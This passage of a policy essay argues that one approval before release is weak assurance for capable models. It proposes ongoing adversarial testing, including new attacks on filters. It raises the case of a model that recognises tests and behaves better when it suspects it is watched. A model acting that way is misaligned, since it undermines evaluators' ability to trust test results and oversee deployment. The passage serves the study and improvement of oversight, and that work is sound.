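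If a model recognises tests, a clean result becomes less reliable, but a bad result is still mostly reliable. A tester who gets a full set of dangerous instructions out of a model has shown that the safeguards can fail, whether or not the model recognised the test. If the tester gets nothing, the safeguards may be strong, or the model may be more careful when it detects a test. Clean results from repeating the same laboratory test every six months would then be as doubtful as the first.

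The problem affects the test before release at least as badly, so it is a poor reason to rely on that test alone. Before release, evaluators work mostly with artificial situations. Afterwards, the provider can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real conversations. If Heron refused 99% of one kind of dangerous request in tests but only 90% of similar requests from customers, the provider would have good reason to doubt the tests. Evaluators could also disguise tests better by copying the style of real use. They would still have trouble with a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being watched.

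### When one approval could be enough

One approval is most defensible for a model that could do little harm even without its safeguards. An inexpensive capability test, repeated when better tools appear, would show whether this is still true. One approval may also be enough if the provider will withdraw the model everywhere, including from other companies' services, within a few months of release. The service lives of recent models suggest this is unusual.

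Relying on a single approval before release is hardest to defend for a capable model that stays on its provider's servers for a year or more and depends on filters to keep it from causing harm. *Certified Safe*'s arrangement, in which the approval lasts but testing continues, would suit such a model better than a certificate that expires automatically, because customers could keep using the model during testing. The periodic tests would have to include new attacks on the filters.

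Developers have moved only part of the way towards this. In June, Anthropic promised to give the US government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to share new safeguards for independent testing after a significant jailbreak. Anthropic's own policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. But neither the promises nor the policy sets a date by which outsiders must adversarially test a deployed model that has given no cause for alarm.
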